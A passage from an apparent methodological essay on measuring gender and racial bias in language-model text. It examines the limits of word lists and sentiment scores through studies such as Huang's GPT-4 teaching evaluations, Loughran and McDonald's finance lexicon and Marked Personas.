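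A more serious problem is that Huang picked the words after seeing the counts. Suppose the engineering evaluations contained 80 adjectives with seven occurrences each, and GPT-4 was equally likely to use each one for either gender. About ten would still split 6 to 1 or 7 to 0 by chance. A researcher who looked only at the most uneven words would find an apparent gender difference every time. Huang also picked engineering for its large difference in sentiment scores, which adds to the problem.

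The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, multiplies each probability by the number of words compared. The 0.013 for "available" would stay below the usual threshold of 0.05 with three words but not with four. The 0.004 for the full count would stay below it with 11, but the engineering lists alone contain 20 words, so neither word passes.

The Bonferroni correction is strict, though, and it treats "available" like an arbitrary word. Huang cites research from 1982 in which students saw female teachers as warmer and expected more personal support from them, so there was already reason to expect a difference in this direction. The other words for support on the women's lists also fit this expectation. So it is plausible that GPT-4 wrote more often about Mary Woods's willingness to see students than about John Woods's. Generating new evaluations and counting only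 "available", by a rule fixed beforehand, would have tested this. The result for "admirable" gives no good reason to look for an explanation other than chance.

Reporting the number of comparisons helps readers judge how many findings could be false alarms. Baldwin (2025), in *Implicit Biases in Large Vision-Language Models in Classroom Contexts*, tested whether race and gender shown in images affected a model's evaluations. Of the 32 comparisons (four criteria, four teaching contexts and two factors), 18 showed signs of bias. If each comparison had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, one or two false alarms would be expected. Huang does not report the number of comparisons for the adjectives, so readers cannot make this calculation.

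Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4, so Huang's findings about it are not evidence of how a model in use today would describe Mary Woods. The comparison between the count and the reading does not become outdated in the same way, because it concerns the method. In these texts, removing the occurrences of "available" that had another meaning hardly changed the result for that word.

A difference in vocabulary between GPT-4's evaluations of two teachers does not mean that one teacher's were less favourable. Morehouse et al. (2024), in *Bias Transmission in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 strongly associated surgeons with men and nurses with women, yet wrote equally strong cover letters for male and female applicants. Being available to students is a good quality in a teacher. Mentioning it instead of her expertise would disadvantage Mary Woods, but a count of "available" cannot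 show whether GPT-4 did this.

### Sentiment scores and one critical sentence

Huang also used TextBlob, a program that scores text from −1 to +1, to measure how positive the language was. In engineering, the score was 0.260 for women and 0.130 for men. It was also higher for women in every other subject except foreign languages, where it was 0.188 for women and 0.202 for men. Huang reports that the overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038).

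Huang calculated these scores by applying TextBlob only to the salient adjectives, not to the full evaluations. The engineering scores therefore summarise ten words for each gender, and the significance test compares six list averages for women with six for men. Recalculating the test from the 12 published scores gives almost exactly Huang's result. Comparing the two lists within each subject would give an even lower p-value, of about 0.02, so how TextBlob calculates the scores matters more than how few there are.

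TextBlob takes its word values from *en-sentiment.xml*, by De Smedt and Daelemans. The file often gives different senses of a word different values, as it should. "Outstanding" has a value of 1.0 when it means excellent and −0.5 when it describes an unpaid debt. But according to the blog post *How to calculate sentiment value in TextBlob library?*, which reproduces the program's code, TextBlob averages all the entries for a word when it loads the file. The four entries for "outstanding" average 0.5, so the word gets half the maximum positive value even when it describes a teacher, partly because the average includes the debt sense.

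The averages have odd effects on the engineering lists. "Active", which is on the women's list, has three entries with the same definition and values of 0.2, −0.2 and −0.4, so its average in TextBlob is slightly negative. "Many", on the men's list, added a good deal to the men's score because its value is 0.5, higher than the 0.4 for "available". "Admirable", which Huang chose as the clearest example of praise for men, has no entry and so added nothing positive to their score.

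TextBlob has some rules for context, such as scoring "great" at 0.8 but "not great" at −0.4. These rules had no effect here, because a bare list of adjectives contains no negations. Huang acknowledges that a fixed sentiment lexicon can miss how people use words in teaching evaluations. The engineering scores have a more serious problem, because they depend on "many" and leave out "admirable".

Huang argues that the findings are more credible because several methods agree, but these methods are not independent. The sentiment scores, an association test and the choice of the two words for the reading all relied on the same lists of salient adjectives. A chance feature of those lists could therefore affect all the later results.

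Huang contrasts the higher sentiment scores for women with the only negative sentence among the 23, the one about materials being available earlier. Because that sentence was about a woman, Huang concludes that women are "more often subjected to negative reviews". Huang is right that a positive average can hide criticism, since TextBlob scores "available" as 0.4 even in this sentence, where the student is complaining. But this single sentence cannot show that GPT-4 criticised women more.

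If both sentences about materials concerned Mary Woods, 15 of the 23 sentences were about her and eight were about John Woods, so a single criticism placed at random would have been about her 65 per cent of the time. Eight sentences without criticism are also too few to show that GPT-4 rarely criticised him. Even if 31 per cent of all such sentences about him were critical, a sample of eight would contain no criticism about one time in 20.

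The choice of words makes the comparison even more uneven. Six of the eight sentences about John Woods were included because they contain "admirable", and a sentence that calls something admirable is very unlikely to be a complaint. A complaint is easier to imagine in the 16 sentences with "available", of which 14 are about Mary Woods and two are about John Woods. A criticism placed at random among those 16 would be about her 88 per cent of the time.

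To compare criticism of the two teachers, Huang would have needed to read all 60 engineering evaluations or a random sample of their sentences. Other subjects might have given different results. The men's list for computer science includes "slow", "difficult" and "minor", any of which could come from a complaint about John Woods, but Huang did not read the computer science evaluations.

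## When changes of meaning distort a score and when they cancel out

Reading the sentences barely changed the result for "available" in Huang's engineering evaluations, but it could reverse the result for another word or other texts. The effect depends on how often the word has the target meaning in the texts about each group.

### The argument against word lists

The argument against treating a word count as a measure of bias has three premises and a conclusion:

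1. A lexicon-based metric gives every occurrence of a word the same value.
2. Occurrences of the same word differ in what they convey about a person.
3. The mix of meanings may differ between texts about different groups.
4. Therefore, nobody should read a difference in scores as a difference in treatment without checking what the words meant.

Word lists give each word a fixed value by design, and recent surveys still describe them that way, including *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). But a fixed value can be a good average. If half the occurrences of "warm" praise a person and half describe something else, a value of 0.5 is wrong for every sentence but gives the right total. Compilers can also leave out ambiguous words. For a lexicon of economic terms, Barbaglia, Consoli and colleagues (2024), in *Sentiment Analysis of Economic Text*,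 had ten people score each word and kept only those with little or no ambiguity about whether they were positive or negative. An average value is still only right for texts with the mix of meanings that the compilers had in mind.

A word's meaning may vary very little within one kind of text. In company reports, for example, "liability" is nearly always an accounting term, so a list made for those reports can give it one value and seldom be wrong. This is a good defence of lists that researchers have built for the texts they study. It is a weaker defence of bias studies that borrow a list from social psychology and apply it to résumés or messages about energy policy.

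The third premise is only that the mix of meanings *may* differ between groups. When one model writes all the texts from matched prompts, there is no obvious reason for letters about women to mention warm climates more often than letters about men do. However, even with matched prompts, a model could treat the groups differently by using the same word differently, for example by calling men's proofs and women's patience "admirable".

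A defender of word lists can reply that checking occurrences also introduces errors. *MABPD* (2026) presents a system for detecting bias that includes a lexicon of 451 entries for American political news. Its authors wrote the entries themselves, and they note that even trained experts agree little on which words are biased. If readers disagree about what an occurrence conveys, checking replaces one uncertain number with another. A more reasonable conclusion is that researchers need enough evidence about the mix of meanings to rule out a difference large enough to change their result, and they can calculate how large that is.

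### How the mix of meanings changes a ratio

Suppose a word occurs $C_A$ times in texts about group A and $C_B$ times in texts about group B. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of these occurrences that carry the target meaning. The numbers of relevant occurrences are then $T_A = p_A C_A$ and $T_B = p_B C_B$, and dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{T_A}{T_B} = \frac{C_A}{C_B} \times \frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

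The true ratio equals the counted ratio times the ratio of the shares. The table shows four cases, with women as group A and men as group B.

| Case | Counted (women, men) | Share with the target meaning | Relevant (women, men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 40, 20 | 0.5, 0.5 | 20, 10 |
| Hidden difference | 20, 20 | 0.9, 0.3 | 18, 6 |
| False difference | 30, 10 | 0.3, 0.9 | 9, 9 |
| Reversed difference | 30, 20 | 0.3, 0.9 | 9, 18 |

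Changes of meaning can hide a difference. Suppose "warm" occurs 20 times in letters about women and 20 times in letters about men. In the letters about women, 18 of the uses describe the woman's manner. In the letters about men, only six describe the man's manner, and the other 14 describe things such as the warm reception of his book. The program counts the same number for both, although the letters describe women as warm three times as often as men.

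With equal shares, the ratio is 2 whether one counts all occurrences or only the relevant ones. But the absolute gap is 20 occurrences in the raw count and 10 in the relevant one, because the raw count inflates the gap by a factor of $1/p$. This matters for any standard that limits the gap, such as Gallegos and colleagues' definition of group fairness, which requires the difference between groups to be no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. With a tolerance of 15 occurrences, the model in the first row would fail on the raw count and pass on the relevant one.

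Odds ratios behave almost the same way as long as the word is a small part of the vocabulary. In the earlier example of "warm", the odds ratio changes from 0.48 to 0.49 if only half of the occurrences in each set describe a person.

The formula also shows which findings are fragile. Wan and colleagues' odds ratio of 1.18 for agentic words would almost disappear if 75 per cent of those words in letters about men, and 89 per cent in letters about women, presented the person as agentic, and a difference of that size is easy to imagine. For "available" in Huang's study, the counted ratio was 7 to 1, so the difference would disappear only if the share of uses with the relevant meaning were one-seventh as large for women as for men. The true ratio is at least the counted ratio times the share in the group with the higher count, because no share can exceed 1. A researcher can therefore sometimes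 establish that the difference is real by reading only the occurrences about women.

A list of several words can hide a difference between genders even when each word has the same mix of meanings for both. Suppose that 90 per cent of the occurrences of "warm" and 30 per cent of the occurrences of "support" describe a caring person, whether the text is about women or men. Texts about women contain "warm" 20 times and "support" 10 times, and texts about men contain "warm" 10 times and "support" 20 times. The list gives 30 hits for each group, but the number that describe a caring person is 18 + 3 = 21 for women and 9 + 6 = 15 for men. The totals hide this difference because they count both words equally, although "warm" describes a caring person more often and is more frequent in the texts about women.

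### Wrong hits and missed expressions

A wrong hit is an occurrence that a program counts even though it lacks the target meaning. Words with several meanings cause wrong hits, and so do words that describe something other than the person. A list can also miss what it is meant to find. For example, "She always made time for us" presents a teacher as supportive without using any word on the usual communal lists. Such misses would occur even if every listed word had a single meaning.

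In information retrieval, the share of hits that are correct is the precision, which is $p$ in the formula above. The share of relevant expressions that the program finds is the recall, $r$. If a set of texts contains $E$ relevant expressions, the correct hits are both $rE$ and $pC$, so

$$\frac{E_A}{E_B} = \frac{C_A}{C_B} \times \frac{p_A}{p_B} \times \frac{r_B}{r_A}$$

Misses don't change the ratio between two groups if the list finds the same share of relevant expressions for both. If the shares differ, misses alone can create a difference. Suppose texts about women and texts about men each contain 20 supportive remarks, and a list finds 90 per cent of those about women but 50 per cent of those about men. The count is then 18 to 10, even though every hit is correct. The feminine insults missing from the Italian part of HurtLex are a real case of unequal recall. Researchers can estimate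 precision by reading the occurrences of listed words, but to estimate recall they must also read sentences that contain no listed word.

Epidemiologists have studied the same problem, because hospital records also contain false diagnoses and omit real ones. In an example from *Drug exposure misclassification in pharmacoepidemiology*, some patients have a condition that doubles their risk of an illness, and a database records 90 per cent of their drug use but only 50 per cent of everyone else's. A drug with no effect on the illness would then appear to raise the risk by 10 per cent.

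Medical researchers often assume equal error rates, which is different from assuming equal shares. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* considers a group of 100 people, 10 of them ill, and a test that detects 70 per cent of ill people and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy ones. The test would be positive for about 7 ill people and 9 healthy ones, or 16 in all. In a second group of 100 with 20 ill people, it would be positive for 14 ill people and 8 healthy ones, or 22 in all. The illness is twice as common in the second group, but positive results are only 1.4 times as common. Although the test has the same error rates in both groups, 44 per cent of its positive results are correct in the first group and 64 per cent in the second.

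*Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* states the general rule that equal error rates pull a comparison towards no difference. Something similar happens to a word count if irrelevant uses are equally common in both sets of texts. Suppose "warm" describes the person 30 times in letters about women and 10 times in letters about men, and describes a climate or a reception 20 times in each set. The counts are 50 and 30, so the ratio is 1.7 instead of 3, although the difference of 20 is correct. If the prompts are matched and irrelevant uses are equally common, the real ratio is probably larger than the counted one, which is a good reason to trust word lists when they find a difference.

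The argument fails when the error rates are unequal, and *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias* says researchers should justify assuming they are equal. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, call it a widespread misconception that errors only make effects look smaller. Even random errors can exaggerate an effect in an analysis with several explanatory variables, and errors that depend on the group can bias a result in any direction. Their paper is mainly about trained classifiers but says its arguments also apply to word lists.

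### "Tax", "mine" and "cancer" in company reports

The best-known study of wrong hits comes from finance. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, examined 50,115 annual reports, about 2.5 billion words, that American companies filed with the securities regulator between 1994 and 2008. Other researchers had measured the tone of such texts with a list of negative words that Harvard researchers had compiled for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald found that 73.8 per cent of the negative word count came from words that are not usually negative in finance. "Tax" alone made up 4.8 per cent of the count, and "vice" made up 1.5 per cent, mostly because it appears in the job title "vice-president".

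The 73.8 per cent figure is based on Loughran and McDonald's judgement of how companies typically use each word, since nobody could read every occurrence in 2.5 billion words. They counted "liability" as never negative and "loss" as always negative, so the true share of wrong hits could be somewhat higher or lower, but the error is so large that the exact figure hardly matters.

Some wrong hits did more harm than others. Nearly every company writes about tax, whether it is doing well or badly. Loughran and McDonald argue that "tax" therefore mostly adds noise, which makes a real relationship between tone and share prices harder to detect. "Mine" is more harmful because its wrong hits are concentrated in one industry. It was the most common "negative" word in the reports of coal and precious-metal companies, and it made up over a quarter of the negative count in the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene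 Mines. "Cancer" was the tenth most common "negative" word in drug companies' reports. If mining shares fell because the price of gold fell, a researcher using the Harvard list might conclude that gloomy language predicts losses, when a high negative count only showed that a company was in mining.

Bias studies could have the same problem with occupations. If a model casts women as nurses more often than it does men, "care" in "intensive care" will raise the women's communal score. The model may well be stereotyping the women's jobs, but the score would suggest that the model described their characters differently.

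Loughran and McDonald tried two remedies, the first of which was a word list made for the field. They examined every word that occurred in at least 5 per cent of the reports, considered its most likely use there and arrived at 2,337 negative words, counting inflected forms. About half were also on the expanded Harvard list. The additions included "felony", "litigation" and "misstatement".

Their second remedy was term weighting, which reduces the influence of very common words. The weight of a word in a report is

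$$w = \frac{1+\log f}{1+\log a}\,\log\frac{N}{d}$$

where $f$ is the number of times the word occurs in the report, $a$ is the average count of the words in that report, $N$ is the number of reports and $d$ is the number that contain the word. A word found in 90 per cent of reports has a last factor of about 0.1, and a word found in 1 per cent has one of about 4.6. Words like "tax" therefore nearly disappear from the score.

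To test the remedies, Loughran and McDonald checked whether companies with more negative reports had lower share returns, relative to the market, in the four days from the filing date. They measured the strength of the evidence with a t-statistic, which is usually considered significant beyond about −2 or 2. With simple proportions, the t-statistic was −1.35 for the Harvard list and −2.64 for the finance list. Term weighting changed these to −3.16 and −3.11, making the evidence about equally strong for both lists.

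Loughran and McDonald still recommend their own list, because weighting does not stop "mine" from acting as a proxy for the mining industry. It may even make this worse, since the formula gives more weight to words that occur in few reports. The practical gains were also small. Even with weighting and all the other variables, the analysis explained only about 2.6 per cent of the variation in returns. In a separate sample of news stories, the correlation with same-day returns was −0.039 for the Harvard list and −0.044 for the finance list.

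A list made for one field may not suit a related one. Barbaglia and colleagues found that about half the terms on Loughran and McDonald's lists never appeared in 13 million British and American newspaper articles. The lists also lacked "fall" and "rise", which each occurred more than 50,000 times in their sample of economic news. Removing ambiguous words can widen such gaps, because common words like "fall" tend to have many uses. A compiler who wants fewer false matches may therefore have to leave out more relevant words.

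### Do errors cancel in large samples?

Many researchers accept that word lists mis-score single sentences but expect the errors to cancel out over enough text. Dodds, Harris and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network*, relied on this when they measured the mood of Twitter from 46 billion words by over 63 million users. They had 50 people rate each of 10,222 common words from 1 to 9 for how happy it made them feel. "Laughter" averaged 8.50 and "terrorist" 1.30. A text's score was the average rating of its words, excluding those rated close to the neutral value of 5. *Visitors to urban greenspace have higher sentiment and lower negativity on Twitter* (2018), which used the same ratings, cites earlier work suggesting that a sample of over 1,000 words gives a reliable estimate.

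The reasoning holds when errors are random and equally common in everything the researcher compares. *A Comparison of Lexicon-Based and ML-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2023) states that a large quantity of text helps if the errors are not connected. When the errors depend on the group, more text doesn't help. With shares of 0.9 and 0.3, 20 million occurrences in each group would produce the same false tie as 20, and researchers would trust it more.

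Dodds and colleagues' data contain an example of connected errors. Use of the word "lost" peaked sharply when the television series *Lost* was on. If a list gives "lost" a low value, as one would expect, Twitter will seem sadder during each episode. A larger sample cannot remove the dip, because viewers tweet about the programme at the same time.

In *Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion*, Wahle, Vishnubhotla and colleagues (2025) accept that trained models are more accurate for a single sentence, but consider word lists sufficient for comparing large groups of texts or following changes over time. They cite Teodorescu and Mohammad, who used word lists to draw curves of emotion over time in social media posts. The curves correlated above 0.9 with curves from posts whose emotions were already labelled. According to *Emotion Granularity from Text* (2024), this accuracy requires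 averaging over at least 100 posts at a time.

Word lists have done much worse at comparing populations. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared over a billion tweets with 1.73 million survey responses from 1,208 American counties. Counties with more "positive" words had *lower* life satisfaction. The correlation was −0.21 for the positive emotion list of LIWC, a widely used word-counting program, and −0.27 for the ratings that Dodds and colleagues had collected. The negative emotion lists did work as expected.

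A few very frequent words caused much of the distortion. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of all the positive LIWC words in the tweets, and all three were more common in poorer and less happy counties. When Jaidka and colleagues removed them, the correlation between LIWC's positive words and happiness rose from −0.13 to 0.13. They chose the words after seeing each one's correlation with the survey, so the improvement might be smaller in new data. But a short list of less ambiguous positive emotion words also gave correlations in the right direction, without any words being removed based on the survey.

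Ambiguity is only part of the explanation. People can write "lol" to flirt, to be ironic or to show sympathy, and these uses probably vary by region. "Love" may mean much the same everywhere but be more common in poorer counties for cultural reasons. When Jaidka and colleagues controlled for income and education, most of the correlations became much weaker.

These results are compatible with the accurate curves over time. A curve follows a population whose language habits change slowly, so its errors stay roughly constant, while a comparison of counties involves populations with different habits. An audit of a language model also compares groups, but the same model writes all the texts, so equal errors are more plausible than they were for the counties, though not guaranteed.

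Replacing a word list with a classifier does not avoid the problem. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested Perspective, a program for detecting toxic comments, on 448,000 comments from news sites that people had labelled. It was right 92 per cent of the time, but it wrongly flagged comments more often when they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. When the researchers used its labels to study which comments were toxic, they found a small negative effect of "likes" that did not appear when they used the human labels. They also reviewed 48 studies that used trained classifiers. Of these, 85 per cent reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for classifier errors.

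### Evidence from text written by language models

Most of the evidence for and against word lists comes from human writing. The validation that Wahle and colleagues cite used social media posts and novels, and language models may write differently. Their collection also has 68.9 million texts by language models, including chatbot answers, essays and records of step-by-step reasoning. Emotion words made up only about 0.01 per cent of these texts, while words for joy alone made up about 1.4 per cent of tweets. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 words by a language model would usually contain no emotion words, so the rule of thumb from Twitter does not apply to these texts. Reference letters presumably contain far more emotion words, since they are written to praise people.

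The BOLD study checked its metrics against human ratings of generated text, but it used models from 2021. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) examines newer measures of misgendering (for example, calling a woman "he"), testing how well a word-list method and a method based on the model's own probabilities agree with each other and with human judgement. This is the right kind of test, but pronouns are among the least ambiguous words in English, so even perfect agreement on "he" and "she" would be little evidence of how well the methods handle words like "warm" or "driven".

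Auditors still use short general lists. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) measures whether the tone of a model's answers varies between users. Its 18 hedging terms include "may", which expresses doubt in "you may be refused" but permission in "you may apply online". Its 15 negative terms include "risk", which was the tenth most frequent Harvard word in the company reports and which Loughran and McDonald left off their negative list. If a model explained the risks of an investment more thoroughly to women than to men, the count could make the more helpful answers look more discouraging.

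## When the same sense means something different for different people

Counts of "may" and "risk" are misleading because each word has more than one use. But a word can also describe the person in the same sense every time and still convey something different about different people. Numbering the senses does not capture this difference, since every occurrence would get the same number.

### "Strong", "articulate" and "assertive"

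If a letter says "Dana is a strong leader", "strong" has the same sense whether Dana is a Black woman or a White man, and a reader who sees only one version has little reason to object. (With "a strong man" and "a strong woman", the sense may change from muscular to resilient, which is ordinary polysemy.) The problem arises if a model calls most Black women strong and rarely uses the word for anyone else. That pattern appears across many texts, and counting words is a good way to find it.

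"Professor Reed, who teaches law, is articulate" means that he expresses himself clearly, whether he is Black or White. But most law professors do, so readers may wonder why the writer mentions it. If Professor Reed is Black, some will suspect that the writer did not expect him to be articulate. The philosopher Paul Grice explained that people draw such inferences because they assume speakers say what is relevant. The difference here comes from readers' expectations, and it could arise even if a model used "articulate" equally often for everyone.

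Readers may agree about what behaviour "assertive" describes but disagree about its value. "David was assertive in the meeting" and "Diana was assertive in the meeting" both describe someone who stated views firmly. *Inside the Black Box of Organizational Life* (Correll, Weisshaar and colleagues, 2020) compared managers' written reviews with their numerical ratings at a large American technology company. According to *The Language of Gender Bias in Performance Reviews* (Nittle, 2021), a take-charge attitude typically earned men good reviews, while assertiveness helped women only to a limited extent. But *Gender stereotypes, language and performance* (Della Giusta, Jaworska and colleagues) found that agentic language in reviews benefited women more than men. A word list could not record a penalty for assertive women as a fixed value, because the penalty seems to depend on the workplace.

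Managers can also keep valuing the same behaviour differently in men and women after their wording has changed. In *High-Hanging Fruit*, Wynn and Carian (2025) followed evaluations at a professional services firm where managers reduced their use of biased language. Communal behaviour still went with higher ratings for men but not for women. A word count would have shown the improvement in wording but not this difference.

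### Favourable words in Marked Personas

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) developed a way to find patterns like the one imagined for "strong". They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write personas, short portrayals of imagined people, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered 15 combinations of five racial or ethnic groups and three genders. For each combination, each model answered six prompts 15 times, producing 90 personas per combination and 2,700 across both models.

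The name refers to markedness, the linguistic idea that a default form has no label while other forms do, as English plurals have an "-s". American texts typically mention a person's race only if the person is not White. Cheng and colleagues therefore treated White people and men as the defaults and looked for words that distinguished the other groups from them.

Their score improves on the plain odds ratio by allowing for how often a word occurs. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, use the same method, and their formula is, in slightly different notation,

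$$z = \frac{\log\dfrac{c_1+k}{N_1-c_1+K-k}-\log\dfrac{c_2+k}{N_2-c_2+K-k}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{c_1+k}+\dfrac{1}{c_2+k}}}$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the word's counts in the texts about the two groups, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the total numbers of words in those texts. $k$ is the word's count in a larger background collection, and $K$ is the total number of words in that collection. The background counts pull the ratio towards 1, and the square root estimates how much the result could vary by chance.

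In the earlier example of two sets of 10,000 adjectives, a rare word with counts of 5 and 1 had about the same odds ratio as a common word with counts of 500 and 100. If a background collection of 100,000 adjectives contains the rare word 10 times and the common word 1,000 times, the rare word scores 0.8 and the common word scores 7.9. Only the common word passes the threshold of 1.96 and qualifies as distinctive. For a combined group such as Black women, a word had to pass the threshold in two comparisons, one with White personas and one with personas of men.

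The distinctive words for Black women in GPT-4's personas included "strength", "resilience" and "beautiful". Those for Asian women included "petite" and "delicate", and those for Latina women "vibrant" and "curvaceous". The method still counts words by spelling, whatever their sense, so "black" is on the list for Asian personas, presumably because of black hair. "Rich" is on the list for Black personas, and in the paper's example it describes skin.

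Cheng and colleagues also tried a fixed list of attributes that Americans stereotypically associate with Black and White people. By this measure, the models' personas were more stereotyped than texts people wrote in response to the same prompts. However, GPT-3.5's personas of White people contained more words from the Black list than its personas of Black people did. That list includes "tall" and "athletic", which GPT-3.5 also used for White men. The list's insulting words, such as "lazy" and "violent", never appeared in the models' texts, and the list missed the theme of strength and resilience.

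Sentiment scoring would not have detected the problem either. On VADER's scale from −1 to +1, the personas averaged 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5, and none of the main distinctive words was negative. Cheng and colleagues argue that such words can still form a stereotype. If generated texts keep presenting Black women as resilient, they reduce a varied group to one trait. Resilience also presupposes hardship, so praising it can make the hardship seem normal. They cite research linking the "Strong Black Woman" ideal to psychological distress and poor health, although that research is about women's lives, not the effects of reading generated text.

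Even words that contradict a stereotype can draw attention to it. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was distinctive only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. Cheng and colleagues suspect that attempts to reduce bias caused this. By Grice's reasoning, mentioning independence only for women implies that it is unusual in a woman.

The differences in wording are well established. After Cheng and colleagues removed pronouns and explicit labels, a word-based classifier still identified the group for 96 per cent of GPT-4's personas. The interpretation is less certain, because the researchers relied on historical and media scholarship and did not ask readers what the words conveyed. The prompts also named the group and often led to descriptions of appearance, so words for hair and skin were bound to differ, but nothing in the prompts called for resilience.

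### Later models

The pattern also appears in models newer than those of 2023. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, applied the method to five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. "Resilience" was among the ten most frequent distinctive words for Black women, Black men and Black nonbinary people, and "warm" was on the list for Hispanic women. Lutz and colleagues point out that not every distinctive word is a stereotype, and their list for White men supports this, since it includes "feet", "computer" and "beer".

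The models used far fewer distinctive words when the prompt gave a name such as "Ms. Garcia" instead of "a Hispanic woman", or when it presented the person's identity as answers in an interview. Names may have helped partly because the models did not always recognise the group. For example, one model described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a name chosen to suggest a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris.

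Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared 1,512 personas written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 with self-descriptions by 126 Americans. The models tended to use words such as "heritage" and "resilience", while people of all groups wrote about work, family and what they liked. A sentiment classifier gave the Hispanic personas an average score of 0.81 and the texts by Hispanic participants 0.48. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because every prompt stated a race, while the survey only asked people to describe themselves. People also stereotype when asked to imagine being of a particular race. In the earlier study that supplied the human texts for *Marked Personas*, descriptions by people who imagined being Black contained the most stereotypes.

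Readers have also noticed the combination of praise and stereotype. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), participants compared ten personas written by a language model with ten written by human-computer interaction specialists who had little experience writing personas. The model's personas were significantly more positive and more stereotypical, which readers found unrealistic.

In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured bias with psychological questionnaires rather than word counts. They gave the questionnaires to AI companions with an assigned race, using three small models, GPT-5-nano, Qwen 3.5-9B and Ministral-14B. Asian male personas scored higher on submissiveness than White male personas in all three. Differences in aggression varied by model. In the two open models, Qwen and Ministral, Black, Hispanic and Indigenous male personas scored higher than White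 ones. A questionnaire can therefore detect a stereotype whatever adjectives a model uses, but it does not measure how often the trait would appear in conversation.

### When "good" means "good for a woman"

The meaning of praise for ability can depend on what the writer expects of people of that gender or race, just as the meaning of "tall" depends on the comparison group. The psychologist Monica Biernat calls this "shifting standards". In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, she argues that when people call both a man and a woman a "great leader", they probably see the man as objectively better, because they hold him to a higher standard.

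A simple model shows why this matters for a bias score. Suppose praise measures how far a performance $x$ exceeds the writer's expectation $e$. The difference in praise between a woman and a man is then

$$(x_W - e_W) - (x_M - e_M) = (x_W - x_M) - (e_W - e_M)$$

If a woman and a man both perform at 7 and the writer expects 5 from women and 6 from men, she gets 2 points of praise and he gets 1. They would get the same praise if the writer expected 6 from both and she performed at 8 while he still performed at 7. A reader can't tell from the praise alone whether she did better or the writer expected less of her.

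Biernat's studies compare adjectives with judgements on a common scale. In one, people rated a female applicant for chief of staff as more "competent" than an identical male applicant but judged her to have less skill. Decisions can also differ from praise. On a mixed softball team, women got more cheers than men for hitting a single but were more likely to sit on the bench.

The best-known workplace example is a 2012 study by Biernat, Tocci and Williams, who analysed evaluations of 234 junior lawyers at a Wall Street firm, as ABA Journal's *Study Finds Disconnect Between Numbers and Narratives in Associate Job Reviews* reports. The researchers assessed the written comments using text analysis software and trained readers, who saw the comments without references to gender. The comments were at least as favourable to women as to men, but men did better in the numerical ratings that mattered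 for promotion. On a scale from 1 to 5, 14 per cent of the men and about 5 per cent of the women scored above 4.5, and people at the firm believed that a lawyer needed mostly 5s to become a partner.

The link between comments and ratings also differed for men and women. Men praised for high technical competence tended to get better ratings than women praised to the same degree. Women criticised for a lack of warmth tended to get lower ratings than men who received the same criticism. The junior lawyers could not see the comments directly, which makes it less likely that supervisors wrote kind ones to soften a low score.

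This is good evidence that favourable words do not always go with favourable treatment, but weaker evidence about what the words meant. Supervisors may have meant less by "excellent" when they wrote about a woman, or they may have meant the same and still given her a lower score. The number of top scorers was also small. Even if the firm had employed only men, 14 per cent of 234 would be only 33 people.

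Evaluations of medical trainees show a similar but less clear pattern. In *Gender and Inconsistent Evaluations*, a study of emergency medicine trainees, the correlation between positive comments and average scores was 0.26 for women and 0.38 for men. The published p-values imply that the study included only about 60 women, so chance could easily explain the gap. *Gender Disparity in Evaluation of Internal Medicine Clerkship Performance* found that evaluators called female medical students "professional" more often than male ones, but that professionalism was more strongly linked to overall grades for men than for women.

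A sentiment score that favours women is poor evidence that a model treats them better. *Moral Goodness is Gendered* (2026) describes the "women-are-wonderful effect", the finding that people view women more positively than men despite women's disadvantages in society. These positive views rest largely on seeing women as communal. GPT-4's evaluations of Mary Woods had higher sentiment scores, which could reflect praise for being communal, a lower standard or a higher opinion of her teaching.

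However, the evidence for shifting standards comes from people. A language model trained on people's evaluations might reproduce the same mismatch between words and numbers, but researchers would have to test this, for example by asking the model to comment on and rate identical work under different names.

### Can any praise be read as bias?

A sceptic may object that a charge of bias is untestable if every possible result confirms it. Criticism of women would show hostility, praise for their warmth would show a favourable stereotype, and praise for their independence would imply that independent women are unusual. Equal treatment might not count as unbiased either, since Wang and colleagues warn that a companion that responds identically whatever its assigned race may erase cultural differences.

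The same complaint applies to the theory of shifting standards. *Leader evaluation and team cohesiveness in the process of team development* reports that people tend to judge female leaders less favourably than male ones. It then uses shifting standards to explain why a review of 95 studies found that people seemed to rate women as more effective leaders. Biernat Lab's *Stereotyping and Social Judgment* adds that people may set a lower minimum standard for a group but demand more evidence before they accept that a member is truly competent. Unless researchers specify beforehand which standard applies, the theory can explain almost any difference in ratings.

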